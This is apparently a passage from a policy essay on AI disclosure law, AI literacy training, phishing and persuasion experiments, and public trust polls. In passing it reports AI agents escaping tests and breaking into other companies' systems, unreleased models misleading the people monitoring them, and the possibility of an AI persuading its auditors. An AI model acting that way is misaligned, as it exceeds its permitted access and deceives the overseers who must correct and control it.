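SB 53 lets companies initially decide what to redact to protect trade secrets, and they will probably redact too much. An auditor who saw the full document could say whether each redaction was justified without revealing the redacted text.

The worry about attackers is most serious for incident reports, which could show someone how to arrange another escape. This worry justifies giving the details only to officials, but it doesn't justify making the public wait ten months for the basic facts or withholding the company's name once the fault has been repaired.

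Confidential reporting also creates a new target for foreign intelligence services, because one state office would hold records of every laboratory's worst failures. SB 53 therefore allows only staff who need the internal-use reports to see them. If the state later collects unredacted audits, it will have to protect them about as well as the laboratories protect the same information.

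## Can education replace restriction? Courses, phishing drills and misinformation training

Few people will read safety frameworks or incident reports, even if the law makes companies publish more of them. Governments, universities and employers have tried to prepare people more directly, with AI courses, phishing drills and short films about manipulation. Researchers have tested several of these measures in large experiments. Training usually helps a little and a well-timed warning can help a lot, but both work only against harms that people have a chance to refuse.

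### Two million enrolments and a duty to train staff

The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company now called MinnaLearn launched Elements of AI, a free online introductory course, in 2018. They hoped to teach the basics to one percent of Finns, according to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*. More than two percent had attended by the time the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health published *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform now lists over 2 million registered participants from more than 170 countries. About 40 percent are women and a quarter are over 45, so the course has reached well beyond young programmers.

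Many of those who register don't finish. In 2021, the highest completion rates among the countries that had just joined were about 15 to 19 percent, in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Italy, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*. If the same share of all 2 million registrants finished, the course would still have 300,000 to 380,000 graduates.

But none of these figures measures what graduates remember a year later, or whether they treat a chatbot's answer any differently. To find out, researchers would have to compare graduates with similar people still waiting to start the course. The course's makers wanted people to be "empowered, not threatened" by AI, as the Elements of AI website puts it. They never promised to stop fraud or manipulation, and a course can empower people without making them harder to deceive.

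The European Union went further and made AI literacy a legal duty. From February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act required companies that supply AI systems or use them at work to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus weakened the duty on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the law requires no specific outcome, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected that, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

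The old duty was hard to apply because companies could not tell what level of AI literacy would be sufficient. The new one is easy to meet, since an insurer that gives its claims staff a half-hour course on their AI software has probably complied, even if the staff learn nothing. Article 4 also covers only staff and others who operate AI for the company. It does not require anyone to teach the insurer's customers, who may receive a call in a cloned voice or a wrong answer from the company's chatbot.

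### Phishing drills at a hospital

Employers have long made their staff take courses on computer security, so there is better evidence about compulsory training in that field than in AI. Much of that evidence concerns phishing. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its employees fake phishing emails over eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the responses of 19,789 employees.

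The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups of almost 4,000. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link in a fake email saw a training page. Some pages had text to read and others had questions to answer, and the advice was either general or about the email that had just fooled the reader. In the control group, the link led to an ordinary error message.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Averaged over the ten emails in the study, roughly 14 in every 100 untrained employees clicked, compared with roughly 12 in every 100 trained ones. After adjusting for differences between the emails, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made an employee 9.5 percent less likely to click.

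The subject of the email mattered much more than the training, as these five examples show:

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (lowest and highest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
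| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training worked well against the message about a login account, but hardly at all against the one about vacation. By the end of the eight months, 56 percent of all employees had clicked on at least one fake email. Hundreds of them had ignored the first seven and then clicked on the eighth.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who finished an exercise with questions were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than those who had left such an exercise early. The questions may have taught them something, or they may have been more careful people to begin with. Employees who finished a page of text did no better than those who closed it, which favors the first explanation.

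Every employee also had to take a longer security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked on links in the phishing drills. Employees who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue. A company could satisfy Article 4 with an AI course that worked no better.

The study covered one organisation, and the staff of a busy hospital may have less time for training than most people. Many earlier experiments found larger benefits, but Ho and colleagues point out that these mostly used volunteers in laboratories. Participants in one of them spent 15 minutes on the material. A similar earlier trial with 14,000 employees of a company found no benefit over 15 months. In a later, smaller study by the same researchers, training worked only about as well as an email warning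 staff of the consequences of failing again. People may therefore gain more from being reminded of the danger than from the lesson.

### Short films against manipulation

Psychologists have tried to prepare people for misinformation with a method called inoculation, which is modelled on vaccination. They warn people that someone may try to manipulate them, then show a weak, harmless example of the trick and explain how it works. The method teaches people to recognise a technique, such as blaming one group for everything, so the teacher does not have to predict which false story will spread next.

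Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five films, each about 90 seconds long, explaining manipulation techniques used in misinformation (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, participants watched either one of these films or an unrelated one, then judged invented social media posts. Those who had seen one of the five films were better at recognising the technique it explained, with effects ranging from small to fairly large. Most of the films also made people better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

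The researchers then ran two of the films as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them. Within a day, they asked some viewers a single question about which technique a headline used, and asked similar users who had not seen the films for comparison. The two groups gave 22,632 answers in total. Viewers did better, but the effect was 0.09 on a standard scale, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth having. That means at most 4.5 percentage points more correct answers, which is a small gain, though an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

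A person may recognise a trick in a quiz and still fall for it while scrolling through social media. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, using one of the same films, about emotional language. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched either the film or an unrelated one partway through. When the feed consisted of real posts, the film had essentially no effect on how much people shared or liked the emotional ones. It reduced sharing only when every post came from a set that researchers had written to test emotional language. The effect on sharing disappeared when the feed also included posts that used other tricks.

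Someone who had understood the films' lesson might still have been right to share an emotional real post, because strong emotion is not always manipulation. That defence of the films does not apply to the mixed feed, in which researchers had written every emotional post to be manipulative.

The benefits also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Texts and films could still be effective after a month, but the effect of educational games wore off faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory helped the effects last. A school that taught the subject once, at age 14, should therefore not expect much protection at 18.

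### Warnings, role play and false confidence in AI

A warning can be more effective when it comes immediately before the danger. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Their opinions moved about half as much as those of people who had read no warning.

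In absolute terms, the warning prevented a shift of about two points on a 100-point scale. It worked about as well whether or not people were also told which side the chatbot would take. Shevlane and Dafoe had worried that warnings would make people distrust true information too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not test whether the warning made people resist accurate and useful advice.

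The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation. A bigger practical problem is that a propagandist will not show his targets a warning. The company that runs the chatbot or the messaging service could show one, and a government could require it to, but that would mean regulating companies as well as educating users. The wording would matter too. In earlier experiments, merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so people seem to need a reminder that the machine may have been told to influence them.

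Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson in which people played a language model in training. They guessed the next word, imitated model answers and chose the replies that users would prefer, to see why a chatbot sounds convincing. A control group watched a film about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended a hotel.

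The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 percent lower among people who had taken the lesson. With so few participants, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds. The chatbot was less successful in all three situations, including the request for charity, so the lesson may have made people warier in general rather than better at spotting a swindle. However, among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more on average to the charity and less to the swindler. These groups were small, so the differences may be due to chance.

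Users can also come to harm by trusting a wrong answer, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Professional knowledge does not reliably prevent this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical cases first alone and then with an AI model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but they sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing the model's wrong advice. Doctors who had been right kept their answer 92 percent of the time when the wrong advice came without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of the time when a citation seemed to support it.

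Teachers often tell students to check whether a claim has a source. These doctors seem to have trusted the claim because it had one. A useful course would therefore have to teach people to open the source and read it, though busy doctors may not have time to do that.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied the tendency of chatbots to repeat users' mistakes back to them. People who began with a worse answer got worse advice. Lessons on AI and on how to phrase requests significantly reduced this tendency but did not end it. The researchers concluded from these preliminary results that teaching users may not be enough, and that developers also need to change the systems.

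People who know little about AI may be the keenest to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in a comparison of 27 countries and six further studies. For example, students who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for their coursework. In four small polls, however, between 64 and 74 percent of respondents expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more.

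People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they generally considered it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. They were also more likely to find it magical when it did something that seemed to need a human mind, such as judging whether a joke was funny. For tasks that did not seem to need one, people who knew more were more willing to use AI.

These studies mostly compare people who already differ in knowledge, so they do not prove that a course would make anyone less keen on AI. Some loss of enthusiasm would be healthy, since a person who understands how a chatbot produces sympathetic sentences may be less inclined to treat it as a friend. It would also be awkward for governments that pay for AI courses because they want more people to use the technology. People who are already delighted with a chatbot also have little reason to sign up for a voluntary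 course about its faults.

### AI against trained debaters

Training also has to keep up with AI systems that are getting better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They then exchanged typed messages with members of the public. On average, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 percentage points towards the side they were arguing for, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

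Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each earlier conversation had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their effect on opinions by about one percentage point, which may have been due to chance, and they remained about four points behind the AI.

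The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 normally and 12 under the limit. In this experiment, restricting the AI achieved what training people could not, although it would be hard to impose the same limit on a propagandist running his own model.

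The experiment trained the persuaders, so it does not show how well listeners could learn to resist. But it did find that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people's sense of how much the other side had made up was almost unrelated to how much it actually had. A listener who wanted to check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would have about 23 seconds for each. An advantage of the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested is that people can become more cautious without checking anything.

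Knowing more about the issue gave people a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7 points among those who knew less. Teaching voters about housing or immigration, in addition to AI, may therefore help somewhat against AI persuasion.

AI also outperformed professional canvassers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, increasing donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Charities and swindlers could both use this ability, so a ban on persuasive AI would also prevent some good uses.

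The effects fade over time, which should ease some of the alarm. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline is less reassuring when someone sends money during the conversation or votes the next morning. A campaign could also keep talking to people until election day.

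### When attackers send twice as many messages

AI makes fraud cheaper as well as more convincing, so the effect of training depends on what attackers do in response. Suppose criminals send 10,000 messages and 5 percent of them succeed, which makes 500 victims. Training then cuts each person's chance of being deceived by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 percent, which is close to the relative effect that Ho and colleagues found. If the criminals use AI to send 20,000 messages, the number of victims is

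20,000 × 0.045 = 900

There are 80 percent more victims than before, even though everyone has become more careful. Without the training there would have been 1,000 victims, so it still spares 100 people.

More generally, if attackers send *m* times as many messages and training cuts the success rate by a fraction *r*, the number of victims is multiplied by *m*(1 − *r*). Training keeps the number from rising only if *r* is at least 1 − 1/*m*. The table applies this to the same 500 victims.

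| Effect of training | Same number of messages | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cuts success by 10% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Cuts success by 50% | 250 | 500 | 2,500 |

Training that halves the success rate would offset a doubling of messages. If attackers sent ten times as many messages, training would have to prevent 90 percent of the successes. This assumes that the additional messages work as well as the first ones. They would work less well if people grow wary or email filters catch most of the increase, and better if AI also improves the writing. At the hospital, the most successful email fooled about 17 times as many people as the least successful one, so an attacker who uses AI to find the right subject can easily undo a 10 percent improvement.

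For an organisation, the number of victims may matter less than whether there are any at all, because a single stolen password can let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker writes to 20 employees, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

If training lowers each employee's chance of clicking a phishing link to 9 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 employees clicks falls only to 85 percent. A hospital gains much more from a login system that keeps attackers out even after somebody clicks, such as one that also requires a physical security key.

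### Harms that a careful person can refuse

Education works best when the person in danger makes the last decision before the harm occurs. A grandmother who gets a call begging for money in her grandson's voice can hang up and ring his usual number. Once someone has taught her to do this, she can protect herself without help from the police or the company that made the voice software, even if all her neighbours are careless.

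| Risk | Who can still prevent the harm | How much educating the public can help |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, such as a cloned voice asking for money | The person who gets the call | A good deal, if people remember the lesson at the time |
| Relying on a wrong answer from AI | The user | Somewhat, though experts make the same mistake |
| Political manipulation | Each listener | Somewhat, but careful voters also live with the choices of others |
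| Break-in through a phishing email | Every employee who receives it | A little, because one mistake can be enough |
| Attack on a power grid through a software flaw | The grid's operators and the software's maintainers | Hardly at all |
| Engineered disease | Laboratories, suppliers of DNA and health authorities | Hardly at all beforehand, and somewhat during an outbreak |
| Loss of control over an AI system | The developer's staff, and perhaps officials | Not directly |

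In the last three rows, the harm doesn't require the victims' cooperation. If somebody shuts down the electricity through a flaw in the grid's software, customers lose their heating however well they have been taught about AI. Likewise, Australian patients could not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal by being more careful.

Risks also differ in how many people have to behave well. Education that persuades 99 percent of people to ignore fraudulent calls prevents nearly all the fraud. But even if it persuades 99.99 percent of people never to attempt an engineered pandemic, the remaining few may still be enough to cause one. For such risks, the relevant measures limit those few people's access to things such as synthetic DNA or models without safeguards.

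The content of a course matters too. Teachers can describe a telephone fraud in detail, because criminals already know the trick and potential victims can use the description immediately. A detailed public lesson on how AI might help someone make a pathogen would give most listeners nothing to act on, and it would draw a few people's attention to the possibility. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

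People can also learn from experience with fraud, because banks and the police see thousands of cases, teachers can update their advice every month, and most victims recover well enough to warn their friends. But nobody can improve a course on loss of control of AI by trial and error if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Even experts may lack the evidence they need, since employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some unreleased models had misled the people monitoring them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system could use its persuasive ability on the people who audit it.

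One clear advantage of education over restriction is that it works no matter who has the model. Criminals can already download models that write convincing messages, so withholding the next frontier model would do little against ordinary fraud. Restrictions strict enough to stop it would also affect charities that want to write better appeals and patients who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. For fraud and misplaced reliance, it therefore makes sense to put more effort into education, bank checks and better warnings than into limiting who may use a model. This reasoning does not apply to a model that can help someone make a virus.

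### Voters and researchers

Education can still reduce the gravest risks indirectly, through public pressure, and this is probably the best case for it. Voters cannot stop an engineered disease themselves, but they can elect a government that will regulate the laboratories and companies involved. If they know enough to follow the argument, they can also judge whether a restriction is an honest response to danger or a favour to a large company.

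Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the American elections of November 2026 said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their leaders promised to investigate AI companies. In the same month, members of both parties in the House of Representatives formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI laws and respond quickly when systems fail.

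Crediting education with this would be a mistake. The poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter may object to a data centre because of her electricity bill and have no opinion about frontier models. People who said the subject weighed on their choice may still have voted for their usual party, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. That summer's news about escaped AI agents also probably taught more voters about the risks than any course did. The poll shows that many Americans cared about the subject, but not why, how much they understood, or what they wanted done.

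Public concern does not turn into law by itself, either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. Voters who want a particular rule have to keep asking for it after the election, and they need to know enough to notice when Congress passes something weaker.

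If informed voters get their way, restrictions may well increase. After the election the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reports and government authority to halt the use of catastrophically risky models. An informed public could support both measures, or it could conclude that the dangers are exaggerated and vote against new limits. Supporters of restriction have to accept that risk in a democracy.

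The need for more trained specialists is easier to show. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, Apollo's team at OpenAI and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have all had more to examine or repair than they could manage. Money or access would help in each case, but the work also requires people with the skills to do it. Konwinski's proposed research commons is meant to supply more of them.

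Some of what trainees learn will also be useful to attackers, since a person who can repair software flaws can usually exploit them too. That is a reason to combine training with jobs in defence rather than to train fewer people. The bigger drawback is time, since a doctorate takes about five years, while open-weight models have lately matched the cyber abilities of closed ones within months. Governments that want more scrutiny soon would do better to retrain engineers and security specialists who already have most of the necessary skills.

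## Does candour earn trust? Experiments and surveys

Companies often hesitate to publish bad news for fear that the public will trust them less, while advocates of openness argue that honesty earns trust. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly in studies of vaccines and of people who admit using AI at work. Candour about a product's faults tends to make people warier of the product, but it can also make them more willing to believe whoever told them. Hardly anyone has tested whether this holds for AI developers.

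### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a person or company, while trustworthiness is whether that person or company is honest, competent and reliable enough to deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to campaigns that aim only at trust. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust," O'Neill (2013) wrote in *What we don't understand about trust*, because sensible people want to place trust where it is deserved.

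A policy can easily raise trust without raising trustworthiness, or the reverse. If the company that makes Heron improves the locks on its servers and tells nobody, it becomes more trustworthy but no more trusted. If it puts a reassuring badge on its website and changes nothing else, the opposite may happen. O'Neill also argues that clumsy accountability schemes can encourage untrustworthy behaviour, according to a programme note on Global Player, a British audio service. For instance, an AI company might take its best safety staff off testing to write compliance reports.

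Opinion polls measure only trust, even when they ask about trustworthiness. In November 2026, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they consider the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026). The answers can show what people think of these leaders, but not whether those opinions are right.

### Candour about vaccines

The best evidence on candour comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments with representative samples totalling more than 13,000 people. Half were Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read messages that openly described either favourable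 or unfavourable features.

People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. The vague messages, which played down the side effects, lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, distinguishes hesitancy based on reasons from hesitancy based on suspicion. A doctor can explain to a patient who is worried about a particular side effect how rare it is. She has a much harder job with a patient who thinks the government is hiding something, because he will doubt her explanation too.

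Other vaccine research has mostly had similar results, though the effects are often small. In April 2021, British researchers rewrote a persuasive vaccine message to give a balanced account of benefits, risks and uncertainties. People found the two versions about equally trustworthy, but those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted the balanced one slightly more, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

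In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. told some of 2,165 participants how uncertain the figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness were. Admitting the uncertainty did not make people believe the figures less or want the vaccine less. When the results turned out worse than expected, but within the stated range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than people who had not. This suggests that an AI developer should publish the range of results it expects from a safeguard, rather than a single percentage.

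Expressing uncertainty can mislead people when the evidence is strong. Nautilus describes an experiment in which more than 2,900 American adults were tested on two statements by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The older statement described the lack of evidence linking vaccines to autism, and the newer one presented the question as uncertain. People who read the newer statement, which may have sounded more candid but was less accurate, thought vaccines were riskier.

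### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about vagueness probably carries over best. If a company calls an intrusion "unexpected activity", its customers have to guess what happened, as people do with a vague vaccine message, and some will imagine something worse than the truth. Petersen and colleagues' results are also a reason for the company to accept some lost sales, if customers then believe its next announcement.

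But in the vaccine experiments, the warnings came from a health authority that did not make the vaccine, so people could think less of the vaccine and more of the authority. An AI company reports on its own product, so disclosing that its model escaped from a test makes the company look both honest and careless. Its position is closer to that of a drug company reporting contamination at its own factory, which the experiments did not test.

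Critics have also suspected AI companies since GPT-2 of using warnings as publicity, whereas few people suspect a health agency of inventing side effects to advertise a vaccine. A listener who takes a warning for a boast has no reason to credit the company with honesty. Health authorities could also tell worried people that a rare side effect was worth accepting, because they had data on how rare it was. OpenAI said its list of incidents did not show how often such behaviour occurs, so its customers could not weigh the risk in the same way.

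### People who admit using AI

Research on AI at first seems to contradict the vaccine results. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, reported 13 experiments in which those who disclosed using AI were trusted less. They included managers, professors, analysts and an investment fund, and the experiments covered writing, analysis and art. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

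Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether others consider the behaviour proper. A client who reads that her analyst used AI to help write a forecast may feel that he skipped work she was paying for. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded, when people were told about the AI use beforehand, and when disclosure was compulsory.

These experiments concern a different kind of disclosure from a system card or an incident notice. The analyst admits that a machine did part of his job, whereas a developer that publishes its model's risks is doing something people expect of it, so the results don't show that safety reports reduce trust. An incident notice is somewhat closer to the analyst's admission, since it may reveal that the company neglected its duty to supervise its agents.

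Two of the results may still apply to developers. If compulsory disclosure also reduces trust, a law that forces every company to report failures will reduce trust in all of them. According to an account published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann also found that workers who hide their AI use lose even more trust if someone exposes them later. They do not know whether admitting AI use will reduce trust less as AI becomes more common.

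Disclosure may also make people more careful without lowering their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 participants read news articles with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Only the detailed note lowered their trust and made them less likely to subscribe. Both notes, especially the detailed one, led people to check the sources more often. A study of 40 people could easily miss a small loss of trust from the short note, but checking sources matters more than a score on a trust questionnaire.

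### Warnings about the model's own risks

The experiment closest to a developer's risk disclosure is reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026). It randomly divided 500 people into five groups. The comparison group saw only a generic disclaimer like those chatbots already carry. The other four groups read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Two of these groups read about risks in health use and two about risks in general, and one group in each pair also got an explanation of how the risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five sample chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

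The cards lowered trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted the models more than a typical person who read the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones. But people preferred a language model to a search engine for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

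The researchers also asked how confident people were about deciding when to rely on a language model. The cards did not raise this confidence overall, so a warning can make people doubt a chatbot without helping them decide when to rely on it. Confidence was higher among readers who did better on a test of AI knowledge, and lower among those who enjoy analytical thinking less. The test had two questions, so it could only roughly separate experts from beginners.

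The researchers described the risks in this experiment, so it measured trust in the technology rather than in a company that had admitted a fault. Experiments using a developer's own safety report, incident notice or audit seem to be extremely rare, if they exist at all. Psychologists could run one cheaply, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published many real notices for participants to read.

The closest evidence on audits comes from research on certificates, and it is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work in which security seals made people trust online shops more, while other labels, including AI certification labels, had no effect. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which certification raised people's trust before they used an AI system but made them less vigilant. An auditor's badge could do harm in this way if a hospital assumed it covered more than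 the auditor had examined.

Companies may decide that candour doesn't benefit them before better experiments are done. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, argues that companies that disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because most others disclose nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to investors and found that the company involved had reported only 33 of them (1.7 percent) in its own filings. Companies may have announced some of the other incidents elsewhere.

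### What people told the pollsters

The largest international survey took place well before the incidents of 2026. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 percent thought regulation was necessary. Only 43 percent considered existing rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

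Many people use AI but aren't willing to trust it. In the same survey, 66 percent said they used it regularly, and 66 percent said they relied on its output without checking its accuracy. A company can't tell from its sales figures whether customers trust it, because people may use a product they distrust if it saves them time.

Newer polls cover only the United States. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* ended on 20 September 2026, two months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 8 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose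 more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The same | Slowing AI development | 55% call it good, 13% bad |
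| Quinnipiac | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac | The same | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | Americans | Pace of AI development | 64% say too fast |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Americans | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

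The demand for outside safety checks is the most convincing of these results, because Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback in the question and hardly anyone objected. It did not mention other possible drawbacks, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between staying ahead of other countries and developing AI "safely and responsibly". They chose safety by 73 percent to 23, though few people would reject an option described as responsible.

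Wording has a large effect on some of the other answers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 percent a positive one, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone picked a side, and 42 percent said AI was good for society. Ipsos worked on both polls within weeks of each other, so the answers offered probably explain much more of the difference than a sudden rise in enthusiasm does.

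Answers also depend on whether people are asked about themselves or society. Half of the people in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally. On human extinction, 33 percent in the ABC poll called it a high risk, while 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These results can be consistent, because a person can worry about extinction without considering the risk high.

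Pollsters seem to have asked much less about secrecy and open-weight models. They would have to word such questions carefully, because most people would probably support "openness" and oppose "giving terrorists the model", and both phrases could describe a company publishing its weights. Asking separately about test results, incidents, methods and weights would help.

### Two ways to read a fall in trust

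Nearly three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies at the end of a summer of many disclosures. Optimists about candour can say that honesty lowers trust at first and earns it back later, when people notice that the company told them the truth. Pessimists can say that people trust a company less the more bad news they hear about it.

The polls can't show which is right. Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in general, so its result doesn't separate a company that reported its own failures from companies that reported nothing. The news also may not have changed many minds. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in Quinnipiac's March poll. The share seeing a negative effect in the Reuters/Ipsos poll rose three points between August and September, which could easily be chance in a poll of this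 size.

Single incidents are also hard to interpret. Australians learned about the intrusion into the Medicare portal at the same time as they learned that OpenAI had been late to notify their government, so any loss of trust there could be a response to either.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a detailed notice issued by a company soon after an incident, a vague reassurance from the company, or nothing. Everyone would later read a newspaper account of the incident. At each stage, the researchers would ask people whether they believed the company's statements, thought it could control its models, and would use its products. If candour earns trust later, readers of the detailed notice should start with the least trust and end with the most. If bad news simply lowers trust, they should end with no more trust than the others.

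Surveys should ask about honesty and competence separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of attitudes to AI, averaged answers to a general question about trust in companies with answers to two others: whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether they can control their AI. An honest incident report might raise scores on the safety question and lower them on the control question, and the average would hide both changes.

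Even if exposure does more damage than a confession, a company may still gain by keeping quiet. Call the trust it loses by reporting a failure *c*, the larger amount it loses if somebody else reveals the failure *d*, and the chance of that happening *q*. Silence costs *q* × *d* on average, so candour is better for the company's reputation only if

*q* > *c*/*d*

If confessing lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 25, a company does better to confess when the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. Exposure was likely for the edits on the German wiki, but much less likely for the data that a model invented during training. The hope of earning trust is therefore a weak incentive to report failures that outsiders can't discover, which is a good reason to make such reports compulsory.

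### When trust ought to fall

Customers should trust a company's controls less if its agents have broken into another company's systems. A notice that left their trust unchanged would have failed to inform them. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison group, the people who understood language models least trusted them most. The risk cards seem to have corrected this by lowering trust more among people who knew less, which narrowed the gap between them and people who knew more.

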